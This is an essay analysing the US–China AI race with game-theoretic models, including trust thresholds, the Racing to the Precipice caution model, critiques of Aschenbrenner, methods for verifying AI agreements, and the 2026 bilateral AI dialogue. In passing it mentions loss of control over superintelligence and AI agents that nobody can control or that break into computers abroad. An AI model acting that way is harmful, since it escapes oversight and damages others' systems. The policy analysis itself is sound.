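How much trust does restraint require? Let p be the chance that B refrains. A can then expect 4p + 1(1 − p) from refraining and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, and refraining is better if p is more than 1/2. Now suppose that falling behind means subjugation, so that its payoff is −5 instead of 1. Restraint then pays only if p is more than 7/8. The general rule is

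p > a ÷ (a + b)

where a is what a country loses by refraining when its rival races, and b is what it gains by refraining when its rival refrains. Different fears about AI lead to very different thresholds:

| Illustration | Both refrain | Race alone | Both race | Fall behind | Restraint pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Falling behind is disastrous | 4 | 3 | 2 | −5 | 7/8 |
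| A shared race is also worse | 4 | 3 | 0 | −5 | 5/6 |
| Any race is disastrous | 4 | −3 | −4 | −5 | 1/8 |
| Katzke and Futerman's numbers | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |

The third row shows how the speed premise can make restraint both more valuable and harder to trust. Mutual restraint is now worth four points more than a shared race, up from two at the starting point, but each side needs to be 83 percent sure that the other will hold back, up from 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman argue that the necessary confidence falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive than mutual racing. That is true if nothing else changes, but the case for racing is mostly about how terrible it would be to fall behind, which raises the confidence each side needs.

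The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a country that raced alone could control what it built. A government that thinks it could may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and is then back in a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about control don't always lead to restraint, though. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally bad for the United States, it builds superintelligence, even though doing so puts everyone's survival at risk.

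### Leaders and citizens

Both tables treat a country as a single player. But a leader might value world dominance or a place in history far more than most citizens do, or fear losing office for looking weak. If even one leader would rather race while the other side holds back, mutual restraint is unstable, because the other side can no longer expect restraint and does better by racing too.

There are signs of such a gap in the United States. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, 64 percent of Americans wanted nobody to develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this result. But in November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that his country opposes "anything to control or stifle"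 superintelligence, his term for AI in general (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Some who want to wait might change their minds if they expected China to go ahead, so the poll doesn't show they would choose restraint in every case. Leaders can also be more cautious than their citizens, especially if they fear AI will weaken their hold on power.

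Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments that knew each other to be rational might need little further proof of each other's intentions. This doesn't follow from a trust dilemma, in which racing is rational for a government that expects its rival to race, so each government still needs evidence of what the other intends.

### How a close race erodes caution

The standard model of how competition affects safety comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has an ability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus caution wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of caution. A team that wins with a caution of 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

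The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team hates to lose. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it considers that victory as bad as a catastrophe. When there are two teams and each knows the other's ability, the leader's best choice is

caution = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If enmity is 1, the weaker team sees losing as no better than a catastrophe and will give up all caution to win. A leader whose ability is 0.2 higher can keep its caution no higher than 0.2 if it wants to win, which leaves an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If enmity fell to 0.4, the same leader could raise its caution to 0.5. The model measures leads on its own scale of ability, so nobody can convert them into months. But it supports both extending the lead and reducing enmity, since either makes the leader more careful.

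Another, less obvious result is that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. A team that knows its rival is just behind cuts its safety work to stay in front, which it might not do if it didn't know. This is a problem for arms control, because inspectors might reveal how close the race is.

Roussel and colleagues developed a newer model in which two states either pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They base that figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the length of the lead and the cost of a catastrophe, the model has four possible outcomes:

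- **Harmony:** both states fear a catastrophe so much that they pause.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- **Preemption:** both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake it and races.

They conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if its leaders fear a catastrophe enough. That follows almost directly from assuming that the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of victory. The result about subversion is more useful, because it shows that a pause by the leading state can encourage the state behind to race. In the model, pausing is also more attractive when states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, so confident forecasts would push them towards racing. The paper has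 not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

### Breakout and the healthy lead

Aschenbrenner acknowledges much of the danger. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, since each side will want to disable the other's data centres before falling hopelessly behind, and he sees a real chance that AGI will arrive during a world war. He still prefers racing to a treaty because he thinks the risk of breakout would make any treaty unstable.

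Situational Awareness compares two kinds of disarmament in a footnote. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so a side that cheated by building a few hundred more would gain little. A treaty that left both sides with none would be much less stable, because the first to rebuild could threaten the other. The footnote argues that treaties made while technology is changing quickly are also less stable, and mentions the naval limits agreed after the First World War. If a few months' lead on AGI is decisive, each side would be strongly tempted to start a crash programme in secret.

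His comparison also suggests a better agreement. Both countries could keep advanced AI and the ability to resume development quickly, so that a country that cheated would gain only as much of a head start as it took the other to notice. If that took three months at today's pace, the honest country would resume three months behind. If progress were ten times faster, it would resume two and a half years behind by today's standards. An agreement can therefore work with slower inspections if it begins before the intelligence explosion rather than during it.

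Aschenbrenner also replies that a long lead makes the race safer. He thinks that with a two-month lead, the United States would have to rush through the intelligence explosion without pausing, but that a two-year lead would let it use up part of that lead, for instance by delaying six months to make sure the next system is safe. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this view.

But he wants to use the same lead for several purposes. If the United States spends six months of a two-year lead on safety, it has 18 months left, worth 15 years of technological progress at ten times the normal speed. That is less than the 20 to 30 year lead he credits to the coalition in the Gulf War. To keep the six months for safety, he would have to accept a smaller military advantage or try for a longer lead.

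A long lead might also provoke the attack it is supposed to make survivable. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would hold back if it thought it could still win, and that a healthy American lead would end that hope. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal once American victory is certain, including a promise not to interfere in its affairs. But by then China would have the strongest reason to attack and no way to hold the United States to its promise. To prevent a war, the United States would do better to offer the deal while both sides still have something to bargain with.

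### Whether racing lengthens the lead

A country can lengthen its lead by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down. Suppose, as an illustration, that the United States would reach superintelligence in 2032 and China in 2033. An American crash programme brings the American date forward to 2030:

| China's response | China's date | American lead | Preparation time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't steal American research or speed up | 2033 | 3 years | 2 years |
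| Theft and its own crash programme save it 2 years | 2031 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Theft and its own crash programme save it 3 years | 2030 | None | 2 years |

The crash programme lengthens the American lead only if it saves the United States more time than it saves China. In every row, people have two fewer years to learn how to control the system. Export controls and better security don't have this drawback, because they can delay China without bringing the American date forward.

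Aschenbrenner describes how China might steal a copy of an automated AI researcher, take fewer precautions than the United States and reach superintelligence first. A crash programme in badly guarded laboratories could therefore shorten the American lead, or even put China ahead.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, and that it had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent was defending the government's own policy, so his estimate is not independent. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought China was still close enough in AI to believe it could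 catch up. The chip restrictions may have slowed China for now but also given it more reason to develop its own industry. None of this suggests that a faster American programme would lengthen the lead more reliably than better security would.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement doesn't need perfect inspections. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China is keeping its word, but needs to be at least 7/8 sure. Inspections that would catch a secret project four times out of five find nothing. The chance that China is complying rises to

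0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 92 percent

That is enough to make restraint the better choice. If the inspections would catch a secret project only half the time, the figure would be 82 percent, which is too low. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that verification might be enough even if it is far from perfect, provided that it finds a violation before the cheater's lead becomes decisive.

Inspections can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare because a country has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering its security. Inspections work best when the forbidden activity looks different from civilian work and is separate from the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman don't think AI in general meets these conditions, but they think a superintelligence project would, because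 it needs enormous data centres that satellites can see.

This was a reasonable view in 2024, but some of its support looks weaker now. Companies use their largest data centres for both customers and research, and automated AI researchers could run on the same chips that serve customers. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a government could make it hard to tell training a model from running it, or split a large training run among several innocent-looking sites. It suggests that inspectors might have to monitor sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips.

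Better algorithms add to the problem. If they improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips now will need only 1,000 four years from now. At the pace Aschenbrenner expects during an intelligence explosion, the number would fall that far in less than five months. Inspectors could hardly keep up, so an agreement would have to prevent the explosion from starting. It would also need to cover research on algorithms or keep tightening its limits on chips.

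*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and tracking chips from one owner to the next, which could work even if a cheat spread its training over many small sites instead of using one giant building. Inspectors could also use suppliers' records, cameras that show whether anyone has moved or tampered with chips, and infrared images that might reveal hidden data centres. A cheat would have to defeat several of these methods at once.

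Tracking new chips is easier than finding chips already sold or smuggled, which is another reason to begin early. Countries also need to agree on what happens after a violation. *The Manhattan Trap* relies mainly on the fear of a mutual race to deter violations, while *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods of both enforcement and verification. With early limits on chips and several overlapping checks, verification seems feasible enough to be worth building, but it is not ready to support a treaty in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

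### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the US (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). That week Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Bessent said later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

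The incident channel still needed a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. They would likely share a case in which an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. The Super Intelligence Force had told American laboratories to report incidents by mid-October, which meets part of the first requirement on the American side. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as being set up. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

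Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action and not to let AI launch one by itself. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China's official summary promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). It is unclear whether the talks planned for November took place separately from this meeting.

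The military pledge addresses the danger that automated forces will start a war nobody chose. It would be hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell an officer who weighs a machine's recommendation from one who approves everything. Neither the pledge nor the incident channel limits how fast either country develops AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the military agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

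The US and Chinese governments have come to trust each other a little more on accidents, where neither has to give anything up. If they report incidents honestly, they will learn something about how reliable the other is, and the officials who run the reporting channel could later help with inspections. But a government can warn its rival about a runaway AI agent and still race. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.
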